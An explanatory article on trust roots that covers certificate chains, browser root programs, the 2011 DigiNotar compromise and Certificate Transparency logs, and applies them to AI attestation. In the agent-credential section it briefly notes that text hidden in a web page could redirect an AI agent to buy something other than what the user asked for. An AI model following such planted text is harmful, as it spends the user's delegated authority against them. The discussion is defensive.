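# What certificate authority compromises teach about trust roots for AI attestation

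## How a signature comes to be trusted, on the web and in AI systems

A trust root is a public key that software accepts without further proof and uses to decide which other keys to trust. Every web browser relies on a list of trust roots that belong to certificate authorities (CAs), organisations that confirm which website owns which key. Attackers have broken into some CAs, including the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011, and other CAs have issued certificates carelessly or built their signing systems badly.

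AI developers, chip makers and online services now use the same kind of signature to show who released a model, which AI agent is calling a website, or what code a remote machine is running. Attestation is signed evidence about the state of a machine, program or model that someone can check remotely. It needs trust roots as much as the web does, and those roots can fail in many of the same ways.

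### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature starts with a key pair. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature. To sign a file, the owner first runs it through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short value of fixed length, and then signs that value. With a sound hash function, changing a single letter of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

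In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. The private key is a third number, *d*. The signer raises the hash to the power *d*, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder, which is the signature. The checker raises the signature to the power *e*, again keeps the remainder on division by *n*, and compares it with a fresh hash of the file. Take *n* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27. A hash of 8 gives the signature 2, because 8²⁷ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 55. A checker who knows only 55 and 3 computes 2³ = 8 and accepts. But anyone who spots that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out *d* and sign whatever they like, which is why real values of *n* run to more than 600 digits. (Real systems also pad the hash before signing it.)

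If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The check doesn't show who that person is, so recipients rely on certificates to identify the signer. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, defines them as data structures that bind a public key to a subject, such as a website's name, under a CA's signature. Each certificate has a limited lifetime. Because recipients can independently check the signature and dates, certificates can safely travel over untrusted networks.

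A CA is supposed to verify an applicant's identity before signing a certificate. For websites, this is mostly a fairly modest automated test that the applicant controls the domain. *TLS in the wild* (2015) described the usual test as whether the applicant could receive email there.

A browser starts with a limited number of CA keys, so most certificates reach it through a chain. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a root signs certificates for intermediates (CAs that handle daily issuing), and everyone who trusts the root also trusts the intermediates. Suppose someone opens the site bank.example.

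1. The server sends its own certificate, which contains the name bank.example and a public key, along with the certificate of the intermediate that issued it.
2. The browser compares the name in the certificate with the name in the address bar, and the current date with the certificate's period of validity.
3. It uses the intermediate's public key to check the signature on the bank's certificate. It also confirms that the intermediate's certificate marks its owner as a CA, since otherwise any website could issue certificates for other websites.
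4. It checks the intermediate's certificate in the same way, using the public key of the root. The browser already has this key, and the chain ends here.
5. It applies further rules. Those in Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) on the Chrome browser include acceptable key sizes and algorithms, a maximum lifetime, a record of the certificate in public logs, and the absence of any blocked CA from the chain.
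6. The server signs fresh data from this particular connection with the bank's private key. Certificates are public, and without this step anybody who had copied the bank's could pose as the bank.

The root signs its own certificate, so that signature proves nothing about who owns the key. Cooper and colleagues require only that the root's key reach the checker by some "trustworthy out-of-band procedure", and leave the procedure to others. The signature checks therefore end at a root that is trusted because somebody put it on a list on the machine.

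Even when every step succeeds, the visitor knows only that the connection leads to whoever controls bank.example. Fraudsters control domains too, and their certificates are as valid as those of honest sites. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026), a study of Danish web addresses, found that two CAs that offer free certificates, Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services, had issued 87.4% of the certificates seen on phishing sites. The same two had issued 74.6% of the certificates in the study's set of popular domains, so their share on phishing sites is no reason to distrust them in particular.

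### Where browsers get their roots

*OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) explains that very few users could judge which CAs deserve trust, so browser makers do it for them. A root program decides which roots a browser or operating system will accept. It sets rules on encryption, audits and public disclosure, and it can remove a CA.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) shows how much power this gives one company. A CA applies for inclusion, and Google decides at its "sole discretion", requiring that a root's value to Chrome's users exceed the risk of keeping it. Google is also reducing what an attacker can target. It is phasing out roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, and from September 2027 it will normally accept no more than two roots from any one CA owner. Google sends out changes to the list about four times a year, or sooner in an emergency, and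 most copies of Chrome receive them automatically within 24 hours.

Not everyone agrees that browser makers should have the final say on which certificate issuers to trust. European Union rules require browsers to display certain website certificates whose issuers are held to account through government certification rather than by browser makers. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* finds that the requirements of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are stricter and more open to public scrutiny than the European criteria. This favours the browser makers as things stand, but it doesn't settle who should decide.

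A CA whose root a browser trusts can in theory impersonate any website, including sites that have never dealt with it, as *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) points out. A bank that chooses a careful CA can therefore still be impersonated through a careless one. *TrustBase* (2016) cites an older count by Durumeric and colleagues, which found more than 1,800 authorities able to issue a certificate for any site. *TLS in the wild* concludes that compromising one CA is enough to compromise the whole system.

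The 1993 rules for Privacy Enhanced Mail, an early scheme for secure email, let a CA certify only names beneath its own in a naming tree. A company's CA could vouch only for that company's staff, and software could check this rule automatically. Cooper and colleagues prefer a more flexible design, which keeps such limits as an optional field in the certificate. *TrustBase* reported that the mechanisms for restricting a CA's signing power went unused in practice.

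### Three chains in AI

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a vocabulary for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It describes three main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy. A relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to hand over data or grant access. Two further roles support the verifier. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence, and a reference value provider supplies known-good values to compare with the evidence. One organisation can hold several roles at once.

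The result can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and shows it to one relying party after another. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and sends it to the verifier. A web certificate works much like a passport, with the CA as verifier and the browser as relying party. The browser therefore depends on a check that the CA made days or months earlier.

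Suppose a company releases a medical model and a hospital downloads it. The company hashes each file, signs the list of hashes and publishes the signed list beside the files. The hospital's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list and uses the company's public key to check the signature. In the IETF's terms, the company provides the reference values, the hospital's software acts as both attester and verifier, and the hospital is the relying party.

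If the check succeeds, the hospital knows that the holder of the company's key signed these exact files, but not whether the model is any good. A company can sign a model that gives dangerous advice, or one whose training data an attacker has poisoned, and the signature will still verify. The hospital also needs a way to learn which key is really the company's, a problem that Sigstore, a public signing service, addresses. A signature on a file is little help to a customer who uses the model over the internet and never sees the file.

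**An agent's credential.** Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to buy a train ticket. The traveller logs in to an identity provider, which signs a token, a short statement that the bearer may buy tickets on the traveller's behalf until midnight. The agent presents the token to the railway's website, which checks the provider's signature and the limits in the token. The website is therefore both the verifier and the relying party. The agent is an attester only in a loose sense, because the token describes its authority and not its internal state.

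A valid token proves that the provider granted this authority. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people conflate when they talk about an agent's identity: the model, the agent's configuration (its instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority that a person has delegated to it. The token establishes only the delegated authority. Text hidden in a web page could redirect the agent to buy something different, and the token would still be valid. Even without an attack, the same model can respond differently to the same input, so the railway can't be sure what an agent will do even when it knows the agent's identity.

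Many organisations do not yet give each agent its own credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. A website that receives a shared key can't tell from it which agent is calling. The problem gets worse when one agent delegates a task to another. Each delegation should narrow the permitted actions, but there is no deployed standard for checking a chain of delegations.

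A law firm wants to send confidential documents to a model on a cloud company's computer. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor designed to shield code and data from the machine's owner. Christer and Rezabek, in *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, describe the exchange for Intel's TDX, a technology that protects whole virtual machines. The firm sends a nonce, a random number used once. The protected virtual machine requests a report on itself, and the processor produces one containing measurements, which are hashes of the loaded code and data. Only the same physical machine can check this report, so a special Intel component verifies it and replaces the local protection with a signature from the attestation key. The firm can then check the signed report, called a quote, remotely.

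The firm checks the signature, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and confirms that the quote contains its nonce, which rules out a replayed quote. The protected machine is the attester and Intel is the endorser. The firm is the relying party, and it can act as verifier itself or pay someone else to. It ultimately trusts a key belonging to Intel, much as the browser ultimately trusts a root, although chip makers arrange the intermediate keys differently.

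The roles can also be reversed. In one example from Birkholz and colleagues, the relying party is a manufacturer that wants to keep its machine-learning model secret from its customers. It releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has passed attestation.

A valid quote is evidence that a genuine chip reported these measurements after the firm chose its nonce. The quote describes a platform and does not show whether the measured code is harmful or whether the people operating it mean harm. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, adds that even a perfect report on the platform does not show whether anyone authorised what an agent did there. A quote also does not identify the model unless the measurements include the model.

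Sokolov tested such an arrangement on a simulated security chip. One of the chip's registers held a digest standing in for the model, and the signed quote covered that digest, the hash of an agent's recorded outcome, and a fresh nonce. The checking program accepted a good quote. It flagged a mismatch when Sokolov changed the digest, as an operator would by swapping the model, and it rejected both a replayed quote and a forged outcome attached to a genuine quote. The test shows that the protocol works, but not that real hardware would resist an attacker, and Sokolov measured no actual model file. In Sokolov's view, hardware attestation doesn't remove the need for trust, because the relying party must now trust the chip's vendor and the independence of the verifier.

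### Four questions to ask of a failure

A certificate forged with a stolen CA key can pass every signature check in the chain, and so can an attestation quote or model signature forged with a stolen key. Because these signatures are mathematically valid, the person checking has to look for evidence of forgery in how the key was kept and used.

Trust in a signature depends partly on who has held the signing key. Cooper and colleagues advise CAs to keep signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware and to divide duties among staff. Birkholz and colleagues note that some chip manufacturers generate the attestation key outside the device and copy it in, so the factory once held the key and an intruder there could have taken it. If the chip generates its own key and never releases it, the remaining danger is that the manufacturer endorses an attacker's public key by mistake.

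*Who would notice misuse?* A thief with a CA's key can issue false certificates and sign false lists of revoked certificates. The owner of the impersonated site may not notice, because the thief only needs to show the false certificate to the intended victims. Public logs now let site owners look for certificates issued in their name. By contrast, an attestation quote typically goes to a single customer, and a forged one may never reach anyone with reason to doubt it.

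*Who could withdraw trust?* The CA can revoke a certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires. Traditionally the CA publishes a signed list of revoked certificates, so browsers may not learn of a revocation until the next list comes out, an hour or a week later. Google also notes that some lists approach 100 megabytes and that an attacker on the local network can block online lookups. By default Chrome blocks revoked CA certificates, but it blocks revoked website certificates only when the CA has given certain reasons, such as a compromised key. The browser maker can take the more drastic step of removing the root, but this also cuts off honest sites that depend on it, so the decision is rarely easy. For a quote, the power to withdraw trust belongs to whoever controls the verifier's list of trusted keys.

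After Google decides to distrust a root, some software may still trust it. A copy of Chrome whose administrator has switched off background updates keeps the old list of roots until someone installs a new version of the browser. Email programs and other software may use different lists, which Google's decision doesn't change. Attestation has a similar problem, because a relying party that accepts a stored result may go on admitting a machine until the result expires, even if the verifier has since learned that an attacker holds the machine's key.

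## DigiNotar, 2011: a certificate authority broken into

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA founded in 1998 as a venture of notaries. It issued website certificates that the main browsers accepted, certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system. Vehicle registration, property registration and a login service for citizens used PKIoverheid certificates. In July 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's keys to sign at least 531 certificates that the company never approved. Someone then used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. About three weeks after the break-in became public, a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt.

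Most of the evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. Fox-IT's chief executive published interim findings within a week in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave a much fuller account a year later, after the team had copied the disks of 265 systems. The two accounts differ on a few dates and figures.

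### From a web server to the signing keys

The break-in started on 17 June 2011 on two public web servers. Both ran an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a program for building websites, that had known security holes. The intruder installed scripts on the servers to move files in and out of the company. One server's settings contained a password for a database in the office network, and the intruder probably used it to get further in. By 29 June the intruder was operating office machines by remote desktop, through connections disguised as ordinary secure web traffic. On 1 July the intruder reached the part of the network that held the CA servers, which had no direct connection to the internet.

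DigiNotar had protected these servers well against physical intrusion, but less well against attacks over the network. They stood in a room that opened only to a hand scan and a PIN code, behind an outer room with its own electronic doors. However, Prins found strong signs that staff could reach the CA servers from the management network. The servers also all belonged to one Windows domain, a group of machines that share administrator accounts, so one username and password gave access to every CA server. The password was weak enough for a program to guess. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, which would normally have recognised some of the intruder's tools. An intrusion prevention system was running, but with default settings and in front of the firewall, where it produced many false alarms.

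Outside checks did not prevent any of this. A security firm regularly tested DigiNotar's defences. PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited the company, and the Dutch telecoms regulator demanded the latest audit report on 31 August, according to the regulator's later decision on an objection to the ending of DigiNotar's registration (*Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*).

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them in the clear. Fox-IT did not report that any key had left the device, but the intruder did not need to take one. To activate a key, an employee put a smartcard into the HSM and typed a PIN. The CA server could then request signatures automatically, and so could anyone who controlled the server. Several of DigiNotar's CAs signed lists of revoked certificates on a schedule, so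 their keys must have been active. DigiNotar had no record of when its staff had used the smartcards, except for a CA for payment terminals, whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

### Fifty days

The intruder tried to sign certificates on 2 July and failed. The first successful attempt, on 10 July at 13:05, produced a certificate for \*.google.com, where the asterisk stands for any name in front of google.com. By midnight the intruder had made 283 certificates, and 124 more on each of 18 and 20 July brought the known total to 531. They covered 53 names, including Skype, Facebook, the anonymity network Tor, the CIA and the Israeli intelligence service Mossad. Of the 531 certificates, 187 carried the names of other CAs, such as "VeriSign Root CA". None of the certificates that Fox-IT recovered was marked as allowing its owner to sign further certificates.

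DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, partly by luck. An automatic test that compared newly issued certificates with the company's customer records had been out of order. When staff repaired it, it flagged certificates that had no customer record. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates at once, 129 more on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. It also brought in an outside security firm, and by the end of the month it believed the incident was under control.

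DigiNotar never told the Dutch state about the break-in, according to *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a letter from two Dutch ministers to parliament. (The letter dates the discovery to 19 June, but both Fox-IT accounts put it on 19 July.) DigiNotar also didn't tell Mozilla, although some of the false certificates were for the site that distributes add-ons for Mozilla's browser. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* lists this failure to notify first among its reasons for dropping the company.

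DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate, another for \*.google.com, made on 10 July. On 30 July someone checked its status three times from an internet address that had also connected to the hacked web server. The shared address links the break-in to the later interception. Mass use of the certificate began on 4 August.

The interception was a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker sits between a user and a website and reads or changes what passes between them. Besides a false certificate, the attacker needs a way to bring victims to the wrong server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely did this by tampering with DNS servers, which translate names such as google.com into numerical addresses. The attacker floods such a server with forged answers. If the server stores one, it sends everyone who looks up google.com to the attacker's machine until the entry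 expires. This would explain why the traffic repeatedly peaked and collapsed, but the investigators did not know enough about Iran's networks to be sure.

On 27 August a customer of ParsOnline, an Iranian internet provider, wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome had shown a warning about the certificate when he tried to log in to Gmail. (The final Fox-IT report dates the post to 28 August.) Germany's government computer emergency team told its Dutch counterpart on 29 August, and the Dutch team called DigiNotar, which revoked the certificate at 19:09 that evening.

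The certificate existed for 48 days before the forum post and 50 days before its revocation, and it was in mass use for 25 days. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 39 days when the user posted his warning. If it had alerted browser makers on 19 July, they would have had 16 days to act before the mass interception began.

Prins counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran, but the final figures are 298,140 and 95%. Most of the foreign addresses that Fox-IT sampled belonged to Tor, proxies and other services that hide a user's location, so many of the people using them may also have been in Iran. The number of people affected is much less certain, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never made the status check on which Fox-IT based its figures.

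The damage to those people could outlast the attack. An attacker who captured a login cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in, could open the victim's mailbox later and read old messages. The attacker could also use the mailbox to reset the victim's passwords on Facebook or Twitter. Prins advised all users in Iran to log out and back in, and preferably to change their passwords.

### How Chrome caught the certificate

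The false certificate passed all the standard checks, but Chrome caught it through key pinning. Software that uses pinning carries its own list of the keys or CAs it will accept for a particular site and rejects any other CA, even one whose root it trusts for the rest of the web. Chrome's list for Gmail and Google's login page did not include DigiNotar. A reader's comment below Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) quotes the rule in Chrome's code at the time, which allowed only "a very small subset of CAs" to vouch for those pages.

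Google was in a good position to do this because it made the browser, ran the websites and knew which CAs it used. Pinning did not protect people whose software had no such list. Another reader wrote that Google's chat program, Google Talk, had logged in without an alert. Several readers in Iran complained that US export rules kept them from downloading Chrome, so some of the people most at risk had trouble getting the browser that would have warned them.

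Watching for changed certificates would probably have worked less well than pinning. One commenter used a Firefox extension that did this and had seen many warnings about Google's sites for some weeks, but attributed them to Google's habit of using different certificates on different servers. That may well have been the right explanation. A pinned list avoids this problem because it distinguishes an unusual certificate from a forbidden one.

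Pinning protected individual Chrome users from the first day, but it was much slower to alert anyone else. Hoogstraaten and colleagues write that Google detected the attack only when Chrome users reported odd behaviour, and the first known report came 23 days after mass use began. Other people learned of the attack because one user posted a warning.

### "Good" for a certificate that nobody had on record

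Many browsers of the time used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether a certificate was still valid. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to a server run by the CA, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". DigiNotar's server returned "good" for the false Google certificate 654,313 times.

This followed the OCSP standard of the time. Prins explains that a server would normally answer "good" unless the CA had revoked the certificate's serial number, even if it had no record of that number. The rule is reasonable as long as a CA knows about every certificate it has signed. But a CA can't revoke a certificate without knowing that it exists, so the server answered "good" for the most dangerous certificates.

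On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed its server's logic so that it returned "revoked" for any serial number not in the company's customer records. This blocked all the unknown certificates at once, at least for software that queried the server. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, pointed out that people who still relied on DigiNotar certificates now had to query the server instead of relying on the company's published revocation lists. Those lists could include only serial numbers that DigiNotar knew.

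The server's logs were the best evidence of the attack's scale, and DigiNotar had them on its own premises all along. Through most of August the server averaged more than 25,000 queries a day about a serial number that was in none of the company's working records. Apparently nobody was looking for such a pattern until Fox-IT set up monitoring on 30 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend that CAs check these logs for unknown serial numbers. This is good advice, but it works only if the attacker doesn't block the queries, and Prins warned that a careful attacker could get around Fox-IT's monitoring.

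### Why DigiNotar could not list what it had signed

The CA servers kept their logs only on their own disks. The intruder had administrator rights on these servers and could alter the logs, so although suspicious entries were useful clues, their absence did not show that a server was untouched. On the server that issued government certificates, somebody had switched off logging for eight hours in the early morning of 2 July. On other servers, Fox-IT found that the intruder had deleted database records. The HSM's logs were no help either, because the device erased them whenever it lost power and DigiNotar had not stored them elsewhere.

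Even an intact log would not have been enough to revoke the false certificates, because the software recorded the name on each new certificate but not the serial number a CA needs to revoke it. Of the 531 false certificates in the logs, investigators found 332 in the databases, the same number DigiNotar had revoked in July. They knew of one more, the Google certificate, because the Iranian user had posted it. They never recovered the remaining 198.

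The Google certificate's serial number survived only in a database file that someone had deleted from the server. When DigiNotar's staff wanted to revoke the certificate on 29 August, they couldn't find it in their management software, so they had to create a second certificate with the same serial number and revoke that one.

The figure of 531 is therefore a minimum. Fox-IT recognised the false certificates by their odd names, such as that of the CIA, which a small Dutch CA had no reason to certify, so a false certificate for an ordinary Dutch company would not have stood out. The investigators also found 236 serial numbers, spread over four servers, that matched no known certificate. Software errors may have produced some of them, but two were on the server that issued government certificates, and DigiNotar revoked all 236 as a precaution.

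The CA software may also have been able to make a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, with only the key changed. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody could rely even on certificates DigiNotar seemed to have issued before the break-in. The new status server would not have caught such a copy, because it recognised certificates by their serial numbers.

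An attack on Comodo, a large CA, had gone very differently a few months earlier. On 15 March 2011 someone broke into one of Comodo's partner companies and used its account to order nine certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), Comodo discovered the attack almost immediately through an internal check and revoked the certificates. The same intruder may have been responsible for both attacks. A script on one of DigiNotar's servers contained the phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader", which had also turned up after the Comodo attack.

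Comodo's attacker had a customer-facing account, and Comodo could identify the certificates ordered through it. DigiNotar's intruder, however, controlled the machines that kept the records. After a break-in of that kind, even an honest issuer with good investigators can use its own records to prove that a false certificate exists, but not to rule out others. Only a record outside the issuer's control could rule those out, which is part of the case for the public logs that browsers later required.

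### A government that could not switch off its supplier

At first the Dutch government thought its own certificates were safe. Its computer emergency team told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued the government's PKIoverheid certificates separately from the rest, and Mozilla agreed to the team's request to exempt them when it removed DigiNotar's root. According to a Mozilla post quoted on Launchpad, a site for software developers, Fox-IT reported on 2 September that the intruder had also been on the server that issued the government certificates, and the government withdrew its request.

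That night the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations. It took control because tens of thousands of DigiNotar certificates were in use, many of them in automatic connections between computers. Revoking them all at once could have cut those connections and disrupted public services and businesses. With control of the systems, officials could revoke certificates in stages while organisations found replacements, and could watch for false certificates in the meantime.

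Browser makers had no such dependence and moved faster. Google rejected every DigiNotar CA from 3 September. Mozilla (2011) found that removing the root was not quite enough, because a browser could still build a valid chain to another CA's root if that CA had also signed DigiNotar's key. On 6 September Mozilla therefore released versions of Firefox that explicitly blocked DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediates. Other software makers kept their own lists of trusted CAs and updated them on their own schedules. A notice from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, recorded that Apple had published its update while Adobe was still preparing one for its document reader.

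Microsoft offered an automatic update that blocked DigiNotar on 6 September, but at the Dutch government's request it delayed the update in the Netherlands until 13 September. In a second letter to parliament, the government reported that some organisations had then blocked the update by hand to gain more time. For that week or longer, Dutch users of Microsoft's software remained exposed to any undiscovered false certificate. The government had seen no sign of such attacks in the Netherlands and judged broken connections to be the greater risk. The delay was probably reasonable, but it shows how little freedom a government has to withdraw trust from a supplier when it has no replacement ready.

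The disruption was limited. A few municipalities had trouble with their online services, the bar association went back to exchanging paper documents with the courts, and a new system of on-board computers for taxis was delayed by about six months. The government's plans included using certificates from more than one supplier within a single system, so that an organisation could switch quickly, and legally requiring vital organisations to report such incidents.

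The regulator ended DigiNotar's registration for legally binding signatures on 14 September, and the court declared the company bankrupt six days later. Its parent company, VASCO, had claimed that the breach would have little material effect on its business, which IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* recalls with some sarcasm. Someone who claimed responsibility for the attack online also boasted of breaking into several other CAs, and Mozilla told every CA in its root program to audit its systems, as eWeek's *Mozilla Demands All CAs Audit Security in Light of DigiNotar SSL Breach* (2011) reported.

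By 1 November DigiNotar's administrators had revoked most of the remaining certificates. The Dutch tax administration kept using its certificates, with extra security measures. It depended on DigiNotar so heavily that Fox-IT had been unable to shut down two of the systems for examination.

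## Certificate Transparency: a public record of every certificate

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record website certificates as CAs issue them. DigiNotar could not list what its keys had signed, because the intruder had controlled the only records. With CT, other organisations also hold records, and anyone can search them for certificates for their domain. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), written while its authors worked at Google, set out the first version. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) later revised the design, although Chrome's rules still refer to the first version's certificate format.

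### How a certificate gets into a log

A browser needs evidence that a certificate is in a log, and the most convenient place for it is the certificate itself. But a log can't sign a certificate it hasn't seen, and adding the log's signature afterwards would invalidate the CA's. The CA therefore first sends the log a draft called a precertificate, then includes the log's signature in the final certificate before signing it.

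1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then writes out the certificate it intends to issue, adds a marker that makes ordinary software reject it, and signs the result. This is the precertificate.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, together with the chain of CA certificates above it. Each log checks that the chain leads to a root on its published list, which keeps out spam and ties every entry to a CA.
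3. The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). It contains the log's identity and the time, with a signature that also covers the contents of the certificate. The SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay.
4. The CA removes the marker, puts the SCTs into the certificate, signs it and delivers it to the bank.
5. Before the merge delay runs out, each log adds the new entry and signs a fresh summary of its whole contents.

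The CA's signature on a precertificate counts as a binding intention to issue, so a CA that signs a false one is responsible even if it never produces the final certificate. Logs must keep the full chain so that the CA can't avoid blame by submitting only part of it. Anyone may submit certificates, including a researcher who finds a suspicious one.

The merge delay lets CAs issue certificates without waiting for the log to update, but it also gives an attacker time to use a false certificate before it becomes visible in the log. The 2013 specification put this period at one merge delay at most. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues raised the maximum to two merge delays, or 48 hours if the delay is 24 hours, because a log may answer queries with a summary that is itself up to one merge delay old. By comparison, DigiNotar's false Google certificate existed for 48 days before anyone outside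 the company reported it.

### The Merkle tree and its two proofs

The signed summary is the top of a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a long list into one short hash. Take a log with eight certificates, A to H. The log hashes each certificate to get a to h. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that ab is the hash of a followed by b, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root hash. (It has nothing to do with root certificates.)

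```
                  root
            /              \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
```

Changing any certificate changes every hash above it, including the root. CT originally required SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. Before hashing, the log puts a 0 byte in front of each certificate and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could pass off a joined pair of hashes as a certificate, because both would have the same hash.

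The log signs the root hash together with the time and the number of entries. This signed tree head commits the log to its exact contents, and two kinds of proof use it.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. Someone who holds certificate F can compute f, and needs only three more hashes from the log: e, gh and abcd. They compute ef from e and f, efgh from ef and gh, and the root from abcd and efgh. If the result matches the root that the log signed, F is in the tree. Nobody can feasibly find three hashes that produce the same root from a certificate that isn't in the tree.

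Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Thirty doublings give slightly more than a billion entries, so proving that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one takes at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Downloading the hashes of all billion certificates would take 32 gigabytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has added entries without altering or removing old ones. Suppose the log held entries A to F yesterday and holds A to H today. The log supplies the hashes abcd, ef and gh. The checker first hashes abcd and ef together, which must give yesterday's root. It then hashes abcd with the combined hash of ef and gh, which must give today's root. If the operator had replaced certificate C overnight, abcd would have changed, and no set of hashes could produce both roots. For a billion entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes.

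### Monitors, auditors and browsers

Monitors, not the log itself, look for false certificates. They download every new entry, rebuild the tree, compare its root with the signed one and search the entries for particular names. A bank can run its own monitor or pay a company to do it. Auditors make narrower checks, such as whether a given SCT led to an entry or whether two signed tree heads are consistent. The same program can act as both monitor and auditor.

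A browser checks the signature on each SCT using a list of log keys it already has, but it normally does not ask the log for a proof. Asking would slow down the connection and tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. The list of log keys is in effect a second set of trust roots, and browser makers control it too. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires a log to pass an application process before Chrome recognises it.

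Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two embedded SCTs in a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three in one valid for longer. The SCTs must come from different logs run by at least two operators. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning if a certificate arrives with no CT information. The requirement applies only to publicly trusted certificates, so a company can run a private CA for its own network without publishing the certificates it issues.

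Chrome stops enforcing CT if its list of logs is more than 70 days old, because an outdated copy would otherwise reject legitimate certificates whose SCTs came from newer logs. People with the most outdated browsers therefore lose this protection. Google does not treat issuing an unlogged certificate as a violation by the CA. Chrome rejects such a certificate, but a program that uses the same roots and ignores CT will accept it.

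### What CT leaves open

CT does not prevent misissuance. DigiNotar's intruder could have submitted the false Google certificate to a log, which would have accepted it because its chain led to a trusted root. The certificate would then have passed Chrome's CT check. But Google could have found it in the log within days and asked DigiNotar to revoke it, or asked browser makers to act if DigiNotar refused. Laurie and colleagues leave the steps after detection to "existing business mechanisms".

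An SCT also proves less than an inclusion proof does, because whoever holds a log's key can sign one without publishing the certificate. Hardenize, a security monitoring company, points out that a CA and two log operators could together make a certificate that Chrome accepts and nobody else sees. A government with power over all three could force them to do it. A single software flaw might also compromise several logs, since most of them run the same code.

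Few organisations are involved. Acer (2025) ended the talk *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* by thanking eight organisations that operate logs: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. At least five of them also issue certificates. A CA that runs its own log needs only one other log operator to collude with it to hide a certificate.

Chrome used to reduce this risk by requiring one SCT from a log that Google ran. This made it hard to hide a certificate from Google, but also made Google's logs a single point of failure for the web. Google dropped the rule for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. Hardenize welcomed the decision but thought the system needed more log operators.

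A dishonest operator can also publish a certificate to some people and hide it from others, which is called a split view. Suppose the operator keeps two trees, one with the false certificate F and one with a harmless certificate in its place. It shows the victim's software the tree with F and shows everyone else the other. The victim can get a valid inclusion proof, and both trees pass their consistency checks as they grow. Nobody will discover the deception unless someone compares the two signed tree heads. If the heads have the same number of entries but different roots, they prove that the log misbehaved, and the operator can't deny signing them.

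In 2013, Laurie and colleagues described logs as "untrusted" and expected everyone who used them to exchange signed tree heads, a practice called gossip. They thought misbehaviour would be "promptly and publicly detectable". Certificate Transparency Version 2.0 instead calls gossip an active area of research and concludes that people must treat each log as "a trusted third party". The later view is more accurate, because a proof of misbehaviour is useful only if both pieces of evidence, such as two conflicting signed tree heads, reach the same person.

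### When logs fail

Google's Monologue program continually tests logs for availability, certificate inclusion and tree consistency. The requirements include 99% availability and complete correctness. Acer says that engineers on rotation aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours, that public discussion takes place on a mailing list, and that Google may eventually retire a log.

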